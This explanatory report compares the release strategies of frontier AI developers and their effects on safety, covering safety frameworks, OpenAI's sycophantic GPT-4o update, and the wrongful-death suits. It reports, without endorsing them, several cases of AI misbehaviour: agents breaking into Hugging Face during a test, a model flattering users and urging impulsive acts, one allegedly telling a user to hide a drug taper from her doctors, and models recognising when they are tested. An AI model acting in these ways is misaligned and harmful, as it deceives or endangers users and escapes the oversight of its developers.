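# Product-led, safety-led and compute-led strategies of frontier AI developers and their effects on safety

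## What the three strategies are and which developers follow them

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest existing capability. Among the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes Grok; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. All five offer products to the public, have published rules for handling severe risks, and need very large amounts of computing power, but they disagree about which of these should come first.

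A company with a product-led strategy releases products widely and early, and expects their use to inform its safety work and their revenue to pay for it. A company with a safety-led strategy gives safety research and safety rules as its reason for being at the frontier, and sells products to fund them. A company with a compute-led strategy concentrates on building up compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models, and expects capability and influence to follow. OpenAI is the main example of the product-led strategy, Anthropic of the safety-led and xAI of the compute-led. Google DeepMind and Meta are mixed cases. Which aim a company puts first matters for safety because all three draw on the same staff, chips and weeks before a launch.

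### How a developer makes and releases a model

Developers start building a frontier model with pre-training, in which they feed a neural network huge amounts of text, usually with code and images, and adjust its internal numbers (weights) until it predicts the next piece of the material well. A large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names data, computation and better algorithms as the main ingredients of predictable progress. It also describes the 2019 work on "scaling laws", in which several of Anthropic's later founders showed that models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. A compute-led strategy would make little sense without that regularity.

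The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and further training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes one common form, in which the scores come from a model of human preferences that the developer builds from the judgments of hired workers. This stage can make a model both more useful and better behaved, so it is hard to say how much of it is safety work. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers disagree about this, but considers training on human feedback to be safety work.

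Throughout training and after it, testers check a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and that this limits how well the company can judge the model's safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

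A developer's own staff often use a model before the public does. This internal deployment can expose problems that tests miss. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Internal use also carries risks. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, urges OpenAI to assess those risks before broad internal use rather than afterwards.

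When developers release a model publicly, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warns investors that some abilities may surface only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model at significant expense.

Safety work competes with speed at each of these stages, but in different ways. During training, safety experiments use chips that could be training the next model, and during testing, safety work takes time. A pause in internal use takes a tool away from the engineers who are building the successor, and a delayed release loses revenue and perhaps customers. Staff are scarce at every stage. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering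 projects and moved the engineers to security, according to remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, including those of all five companies discussed here.

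The central device is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

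The same distinction between stopping a launch and stopping development appears across the industry. METR's December 2025 comparison covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five state conditions for halting a release, and all but xAI also state conditions for halting development. Several of the companies have since rewritten their rules.

### Telling the strategies apart

These companies are easier to tell apart by which priority they give up last when distribution (getting products to users), safety and compute conflict than by their general statements of purpose. Each company can sincerely claim to care about users, safety and compute.

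In a hypothetical case, a company has finished a model and announced a launch date. Two weeks before the launch, a safety test shows that on long tasks the model ignores a limit the user has set in one run out of two hundred. The engineers can have a filter ready in time that would catch perhaps half of these cases. A proper fix would take six weeks of retraining on chips reserved for the company's next model.

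A product-led company launches on the planned date in some form. It might launch with the filter, to fewer users or with long tasks switched off, then use what it learns to repair the model. The motive need not be only commercial, since the company may believe that real use will reveal more about the failure than another six weeks in the laboratory. A safety-led company delays the launch and uses the chips for the repair, so it loses revenue now and later falls behind its competitors. A compute-led company might readily accept a delayed launch, but it starts the next training run on time and will not divert chips from that run for a repair. It expects the successor, trained with more compute, to matter more than this model.

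The three strategies lead to different launch decisions only when the evidence of danger is real but ambiguous. If the model had crossed OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons without adequate safeguards, the company's own rules would have forbidden the launch whatever its strategy. If testing had found only a trivial fault, a developer following any of the three strategies would have launched.

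It is also difficult to tell whether a company is safety-led. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. By this reasoning, a safety-led company can launch on time or buy more chips and say that safety required it. No single decision shows which aim the company put first, so an observer has to look at many.

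### How the companies came to differ

OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden jump, which would call for great caution with even weak systems. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment and releases successive models to the public so that it can find and correct problems while the stakes are lower.

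ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made OpenAI a consumer company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, now describes that version as a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also argued that its newer position tips it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Both sides can agree that developers learn from a model's use and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof before a release.

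Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They told Vox they had left to build a company that put safety first from the start. They were not sceptical of scaling, since some of them had led the training of GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, partly on the basis of their own scaling laws. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and says it chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it. It began offering Claude to users once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is the clearest early case of a developer putting safety ahead of distribution, though Anthropic was giving up a possible lead rather than an established business.

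The founders also wrote the purpose into the company's legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

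xAI started late. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, launched it in 2023, when ChatGPT already had a mass audience and Claude was on the market. A newcomer cannot buy years of research or the habits of users, but it can buy chips and build data centres quickly if it has the money, and this probably explains much of xAI's emphasis. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis became the centre of the effort. In September 2026 Musk said he was living in an Airstream trailer to oversee the company's biggest expansion yet, in a story that ran alongside Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The company is now part of SpaceX and uses the name SpaceXAI.

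Google and Meta already had products used by billions of people and large profits from advertising, so they did not have to build an audience from nothing or persuade outside investors to pay for their first large models. Google bought DeepMind, a London research laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group in 2023. Google also designs its own AI chips. Both companies have therefore had less reason than the younger companies to commit to one order of priorities.

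### Where each developer stands

OpenAI and Anthropic have stated their strategies explicitly. The other three classifications are inferences from the companies' safety frameworks, their assets and their leaders' remarks, so they deserve less confidence.

| Developer | Placing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Product-led | OpenAI holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" and releases successive models to learn from their use. |
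| Anthropic | Safety-led | Anthropic gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for its existence. |
| xAI | Compute-led | Musk personally oversees the expansion of its data centres. Its framework, as METR quotes it, lists procedures that xAI "may utilize", and it has no condition for halting development. |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed: research, distribution and compute | Its framework sets thresholds for misuse, for automated AI research and for misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Google supplies the products and the chips. |
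| Meta | Mixed: distribution and compute | Its framework promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Its apps and its spending are both vast. |

Company statements are weak evidence of conduct. The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. Its report concludes that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI offer reassurances that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It also finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This is consistent with xAI's place in the table but doesn't prove it, since a company can neglect safety for reasons unrelated to compute. xAI was the only one of the five that did not answer the institute's survey, so the panel had to judge it on public material.

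### Where the labels mislead

Anthropic has become a large seller of products. The New Republic points out that its prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home will press their employers to buy it. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes it as the first frontier AI company on a public market. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 mentions of the company's purpose in the prospectus, which also states that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Such disclaimers are normal in prospectuses and are weak evidence of a company's intentions.

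In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow frontier development on its own. About a month later, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than slowing the whole field.

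OpenAI does not always put release first. In September 2026 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, presents the pause as a sacrifice that put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman had argued that same month that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, according to Fortune.

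The data centres of xAI, the compute-led company, also help to train or run the models of a competitor with a very different stated purpose. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from xAI's parent group, over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google, which also competes with Anthropic, bought Anthropic shares in a private placement at the time of the listing.

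Google DeepMind and Meta pose a different problem because each could fit more than one strategy. Google has distribution, a strong research laboratory and its own chips, so it can often pay for all three aims at once, and outsiders rarely see which it would sacrifice if they conflicted. The Future of Life Institute also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Meta can release a model to its existing users almost at once and also spends on the scale of a compute-led company, so its behaviour could look product-led or compute-led depending on the decision examined.

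### What the disagreement turns on

The case for a product-led strategy depends on whether public use reveals dangers that testing would miss, and reveals them while they are still easy to correct. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model partly supports this. Use revealed the failures, but the users were a limited group of staff under monitoring, so the episode is better evidence for cautious internal trials than for wide release.

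The case for a safety-led strategy depends on whether research on a company's own frontier models reduces risk by more than the company increases it by adding to the race. The case for a compute-led strategy holds only if a lead in compute becomes a lasting lead in capability and the company with that lead would use its position to make AI safer.

Other questions are about what developers do. Do they allocate budgets, chips and staff according to their stated strategies? Does competition push them all to make the same cuts in safety, whatever they intended? Do they still follow their safety frameworks when doing so becomes expensive? Can outside assessors measure any difference in how safely their models behave? The agent incidents of 2026 are a harder test, because they involved developers with different declared priorities. If developers look alike on all of these points, outsiders can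 infer little about a developer's safety from its stated strategy.

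## The case for releasing products early and to many people

OpenAI argued for early release in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". The company favoured iterative deployment, mainly so that people could practise on weaker systems before a very powerful one arrived, rather than having only "one shot to get it right". It also supported wide use because more people would benefit and contribute ideas, and power would be less concentrated.

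Practice on a weak system helps only if the next system resembles it, so the argument depends on OpenAI's view that AI advances steadily. Even so, OpenAI warned in its 2025 safety statement that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thought the statement was strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

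OpenAI attached conditions to early release from the start. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release, such as helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. By 2025 it had named some alternatives to a full release, such as testing a model only in secure settings, limiting it to trusted users, or publishing tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

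In October 2026, Altman told a Politico podcast that the world should accept some bad things in exchange for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to decide how widely to use it, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*. He said he couldn't promise that there would be no large cyberattacks or scams, but he would not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. A month later, he told the DealBook conference that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026).

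So OpenAI accepts ordinary harms, but not catastrophic ones, as part of learning from releases. Whether that position is sound depends on how well the company can tell, before a release, which kind of harm it is risking.

### How iterative deployment works, step by step

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that, after GPT-4 had finished training, the company spent more than six months making it safer before releasing it. OpenAI releases a new system to a small group first, then gradually to more people. For routine updates to ChatGPT, it runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one.

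OpenAI can also watch for misuse and cut off users who are causing harm, because it runs its most capable models on its own servers. People reach these models through ChatGPT or an API, a connection that lets other companies build the model into their software. A developer that publishes a model's weights largely gives up this control, since anyone can then run a modified copy.

Detection is harder than monitoring because staff have to recognise problems in what they see, including both abuse of the model and ways it fails honest users. Abuse often has a recognisable pattern, such as repeated requests for forbidden material, but when a model gives a lonely person slightly bad advice for six months, no single message looks alarming.

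The company then corrects the problems it has found. The quickest remedy is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The company can also restore an earlier version or retrain the model, which takes longer. A lasting correction includes a new test that the next model must pass before release. The company widens access again only after making the correction. OpenAI defended this routine after the troubled internal trial of its long-running model in 2026, arguing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

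A small trial can't replace wide use because it will probably miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of producing no failures. Testers would need roughly 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of producing even one, and they would still have to recognise it. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily. Wide release therefore exposes faults that a small trial would probably miss, but it also exposes real users to those failures.

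### Time for society and money for safety

OpenAI also argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. It added that first-hand use had brought people into the debate more effectively than descriptions could have. This is plausible, since a school that encounters a mediocre essay-writing program can change its exams before a better one arrives.

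Releasing weaker models before stronger ones doesn't guarantee that society has enough time to adapt between releases. OpenAI itself expected in 2023 that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast, even after a slow start. In June 2026 it supported a proposal for an organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when needed, so that society, safety and alignment (the work of making AI systems act on human values and intentions) could keep pace. In doing so, OpenAI conceded that releasing models in steps may not give society enough time.

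Another argument for releasing products is that sales fund safety work. OpenAI holds that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Such models and monitoring systems are expensive, so a developer without revenue would end up studying weaker models than the ones people use.

They don't ensure that the company does the work, and they bring in customers and investors who want growth. In 2023 OpenAI answered this worry by pointing to a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit that could override commercial interests. Altman gave a more personal answer in October 2026, saying he would be happy to stand before investors, apologise, and take a decision "extremely against your financial interest" for humanity's sake, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. His assurance may be sincere, but it doesn't bind his successor or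 his board, and he also says OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public at some point.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of good judgment. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later the company published a detailed account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which makes the episode a good test of iterative deployment.

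The problem began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

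Suppose a user asks about a doubtful plan to quit a job, and the model can answer candidly or flatteringly. In this invented example, the main training signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model, without anyone telling it to flatter, toward flattering answers in every similar conversation.

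OpenAI had several chances to notice that the new version was sycophantic. Its offline evaluations, in which a model answers prepared questions before release, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched. It later called this the wrong decision.

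The trial users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI was using user approval to check for a fault that user approval had helped to create. A larger trial of this kind would probably have made the company more confident in its mistake.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday, four days after the rollout started, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

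OpenAI also changed its process so that poor behaviour, including deception and unreliability, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

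The episode only partly supports the case for wide release. OpenAI corrected the fault quickly once it was public, and was unusually open about the cause. But the limited trial, which is meant to protect most users, had not led OpenAI to stop the release, and some of its own testers had sensed the problem without help from the public. The fault was also easy to spot, because the model was praising bad ideas.

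After the rollback, GPT-4o stayed in the consumer version of ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, and critics continued to describe it as overly agreeable, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI had removed a sudden excess of flattery within days, but a milder tendency that had been there all along was much harder to notice.

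### Small percentages of a very large public

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentages of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of serious distress. The Decoder converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
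|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign, so adding them would count some people more than once. They also include false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.1% of 800 million users were in danger, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others, it would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 799,000 by mistake.

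The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them may have found help through the chatbot. But with this many users, even a small error rate can affect many people. If ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, it would do so to 12,000 people a week. ChatGPT's audience grew by 60% between April and October 2025, so the share of users who come to harm would have had to fall by more than a third to keep the number of people harmed constant.

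Along with the estimates, OpenAI reported that undesired answers had become 65% to 80% less frequent across the mental-health areas it studied. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On a deliberately hard set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model behaved as OpenAI intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5.

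These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also gave no starting rate for everyday conversations, so readers can't tell how many bad answers remained. It did not add emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models until October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. It had already admitted, after the flattery episode, that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

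In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. That month, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all after conversations on teen accounts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI sent the police more than 200 reports in the third quarter of 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. None of this shows whether the shares of users in distress have risen or fallen since 2025. OpenAI's first regular report on community safety is due in early 2027 and may include more about violence.

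### The lawsuits

Families have also sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. Matt and Maria Raine sued in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam's misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In another suit, lawyers argue that ChatGPT's design worsened the mental illness of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025.

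At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that one court handle the California cases against OpenAI together, and suspended them until a trial judge was assigned. There are 12 cases according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Five of the eight cases discussed in the request for coordination are wrongful-death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order settles how the courts will manage shared evidence and legal questions, not whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

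According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and many of their claims resemble those Meta had settled in August. Bernard and Hendrix also count five private complaints from the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

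The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI later that month. They allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o wrote her a day-by-day plan for stopping her anti-seizure drug in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. No court had ruled on the allegations when that report appeared.

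OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said the model was an older one that has since been withdrawn, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. This is a natural defence for a company that learns by releasing models, but it also exposes a weakness in the approach, because improving a new model doesn't help people still using the old one. Three months before the alleged plan, OpenAI had published clinicians' findings that GPT-5 handled difficult mental-health conversations better than GPT-4o, though those tests didn't cover medication.

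Chat logs can establish what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether a person would have lived without the conversation. The suits also can't show how common such harm is, because lawyers choose their cases for their severity. Some claims may also lack factual support. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

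### Engagement and advertising

A company can measure whether people liked an answer more easily than whether it left them better off a year later. Critics of product-led development therefore fear that developers will train for approval and time spent, and call the result helpfulness. The flattery episode, in which OpenAI made this mistake unintentionally, supports their concern. The Decoder also describes the company as being under intense pressure to grow quickly and turn users into paying customers.

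OpenAI can answer that it withdrew a model its trial users had liked, and that it now trains ChatGPT to encourage people who grow attached to it to value human company. It can also cite the low average time that teenagers spend on ChatGPT, but a low average can hide heavy use by a minority. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and the other 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be under 15 minutes.

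Advertising makes the problem worse. A company that charges a flat subscription wants to keep its subscribers but gains little from longer visits, because each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra money. A company that shows adverts in its chatbot can earn more the longer people talk. It also has a reason to influence what the chatbot recommends, and advertisers would pay to know what people confide to the chatbot about illness, debt or loneliness.

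In April 2023 OpenAI said that it didn't use its models' training data for advertising or for building profiles of people, but this was not a promise to keep adverts out of ChatGPT. There is a fair argument for advertising, because it can fund good models for people who can't afford a subscription. Newspapers have long tried to keep advertisers from influencing what their reporters write. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a rule that advertising income and the time users spend are never used as reward signals or as grounds for approving a launch. Outsiders would need some way to check that the company follows the rule. Without such a rule, a company could repeat the mistake of April 2025 and have a financial incentive to be slow to notice it.

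### Harm to people who never agreed to the test

A developer can restore an old model in about a day, but that doesn't help someone who has already died or lost their savings by following the new model's advice. OpenAI replies that withholding AI also harms people, by depriving them of medical, scientific and practical help it could have given them, and that the company reserves stricter rules for the gravest dangers. Societies treat many useful technologies this way, including cars. The argument is stronger when the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit.

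People who bear the risks of an early release often haven't consented to them. The widow of Tiru Chabba, who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack. If she is right, her husband bore a risk from conversations he took no part in. Even users consented only in a weak sense to the change in ChatGPT in April 2025, because OpenAI had not announced it beforehand. The volunteer trials OpenAI promised afterwards are an improvement, but they cover only users, not bystanders.

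Medicine faces the same statistical difficulty, because rare side effects appear only after a drug is on sale. But volunteers in a drug trial must agree to take part, and a regulator decides whether the drug is safe enough to sell. OpenAI has begun to adopt some outside review, and said in November 2026 that it was bringing in independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research, another safety-testing group, to evaluate its models. These researchers can find problems, but unlike a drug regulator, they have no legal power to block a release.

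Another objection is that the developer itself decides when the experiment has become too dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the 2023 statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The promise might be sincere, but the company would carry on in the meantime and judge for itself when the threat had become real. OpenAI has since moved some way towards its critics, and has paused work on its most capable models for safety reasons. Its November 2026 essay proposed, in The Free Press Journal's summary, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold, which would put the burden of proof on the developer for the most powerful systems.

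### When learning from release works

The harm done before a correction depends on how visible the failures are and how fast the company acts. In the earlier example, a service has a hundred dangerous failures a day. If staff or users recognise one in fifty of them, about fifty people are affected in the half day before the company learns of the problem. Another 400 failures occur if the correction then takes four days, and about 18,000 if it takes six months.

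The flattering update was close to the favourable end of this range because the fault was obvious, appeared in many conversations, and did not harm most people who encountered it. Emotional dependence and delusion are harder to detect, because they develop in private over many conversations and some of those affected would have become ill anyway. OpenAI took years to build tests for them, and much of the public evidence has come from grieving families and their lawyers.

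A visible warning helps only if the company acts on it. Altman apologised in 2026 for OpenAI's failure to alert the police to alarming chat logs linked to a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. More capable models may also become harder to monitor. Researchers now read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but according to Business Today, Brockman has warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

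Failures must also be frequent enough for developers to learn from them. A developer can learn a great deal about flattery from millions of ordinary conversations, but little about an AI system that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do serious damage, because that situation may never have arisen before. AI systems can also be dangerous before public release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

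The most important condition for learning from public releases is that the failures must be survivable. Altman has said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI has never taken such a risk. A developer can't check that kind of claim by releasing a system and counting its failures. It needs evidence from before the release, so OpenAI's argument for learning from the public doesn't apply to risks of this size.

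## The case for a safety-focused company at the frontier

In a 2023 essay, Anthropic warned that some dangers might appear only once AI systems understand their place in the world and can deceive people, so a developer can't safely discover them by releasing a system and waiting for users to report problems. By then, the people checking a system may lack the skill to judge it, much as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's mistakes. Anthropic concluded that safety-focused researchers need to work on the strongest models, and that this requires a company able to build them.

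### The premises and what each one supports

The argument depends on powerful AI coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. In 2023 the company estimated that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had come mostly from using about 250 times as much compute, and that the largest training runs might grow another thousandfold within five years. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. These figures support a forecast of continued progress, but they don't show that progress would be as fast without Anthropic, which the argument also requires. Anthropic has since made that claim openly. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, it calls its position "a calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI "is coming regardless".

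The claim that frontier AI would have advanced without Anthropic is plausible, because OpenAI and Google had the money, staff and published scaling laws to continue on their own. But the earlier work of Anthropic's founders on those laws and on GPT-3 weakens the claim, since it suggests that a small group can make a technology arrive sooner.

Anthropic also argues that some safety research requires the strongest models, because the most serious problems may not exist in weaker ones and some safety methods don't work on them. Its examples are constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow. Anthropic expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models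 will produce convincing evidence of it. It also believes that renting access to someone else's model is not enough for retraining experiments or for interpretability, the study of what a network's internal calculations mean.

This is the best-supported part of the argument, but it justifies only some of what Anthropic now does. The 2023 essay warns against falling far behind the frontier but gives no research reason for being ahead of everyone else. A model one generation old would probably show many of the same problems as the newest.

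The case for a safety-focused company at the frontier has to rest on its influence. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that if alignment research made models more valuable, other developers would invest in it too. It also planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, with an outside body to evaluate them. A company with large sales has more influence than a research institute, since competitors watch its products and lawmakers ask what it can afford to do. In 2023 Anthropic called the relation between frontier capability and safety a difficult trade-off, but by 2026 it had become more confident that the two fit together. Its prospectus lists a culture in which they are "mutually reinforcing" among its core advantages, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

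| Conclusion | What must be true for it to follow |
|---|---|
| Cautious researchers should study the strongest models | Some serious problems don't appear in weaker ones |
| Their employer should train those models itself | Outside access is too shallow for the research |
| It should sell them | Donors and governments wouldn't pay for training on this scale |
| It should try to lead the market | Competitors and lawmakers follow leaders more than they follow a company slightly behind |
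| The world is safer for its existence | Others would have moved almost as fast without it, and it stays cautious under pressure |

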